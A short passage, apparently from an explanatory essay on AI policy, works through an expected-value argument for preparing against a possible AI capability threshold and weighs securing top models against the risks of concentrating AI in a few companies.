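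The difference in the last column is a strong reason to prepare for a threshold even if one seems unlikely, but it doesn't justify every measure. If there is a 10 percent chance of a threshold and a policy would prevent a quarter of the resulting harm, the policy reduces expected harm by 2.5 percent of the harm a threshold would cause. It is worth its cost only if that harm would be more than 40 times the cost. Securing the most capable models might easily be worth it, because it is fairly cheap and also protects against ordinary thieves. A ten-year worldwide pause would have to prevent much more harm to be worth its cost.

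The calculation also assumes that the policy doesn't make the danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI to a few companies would increase the danger by creating single points of failure. Christiano's fear of theft is a reason to restrict it, since every company that holds a powerful model is another place someone could steal it from. Governments could address both worries by restricting the most dangerous models while giving many more people the means to defend themselves, such as tools that find and repair faults in widely used software.
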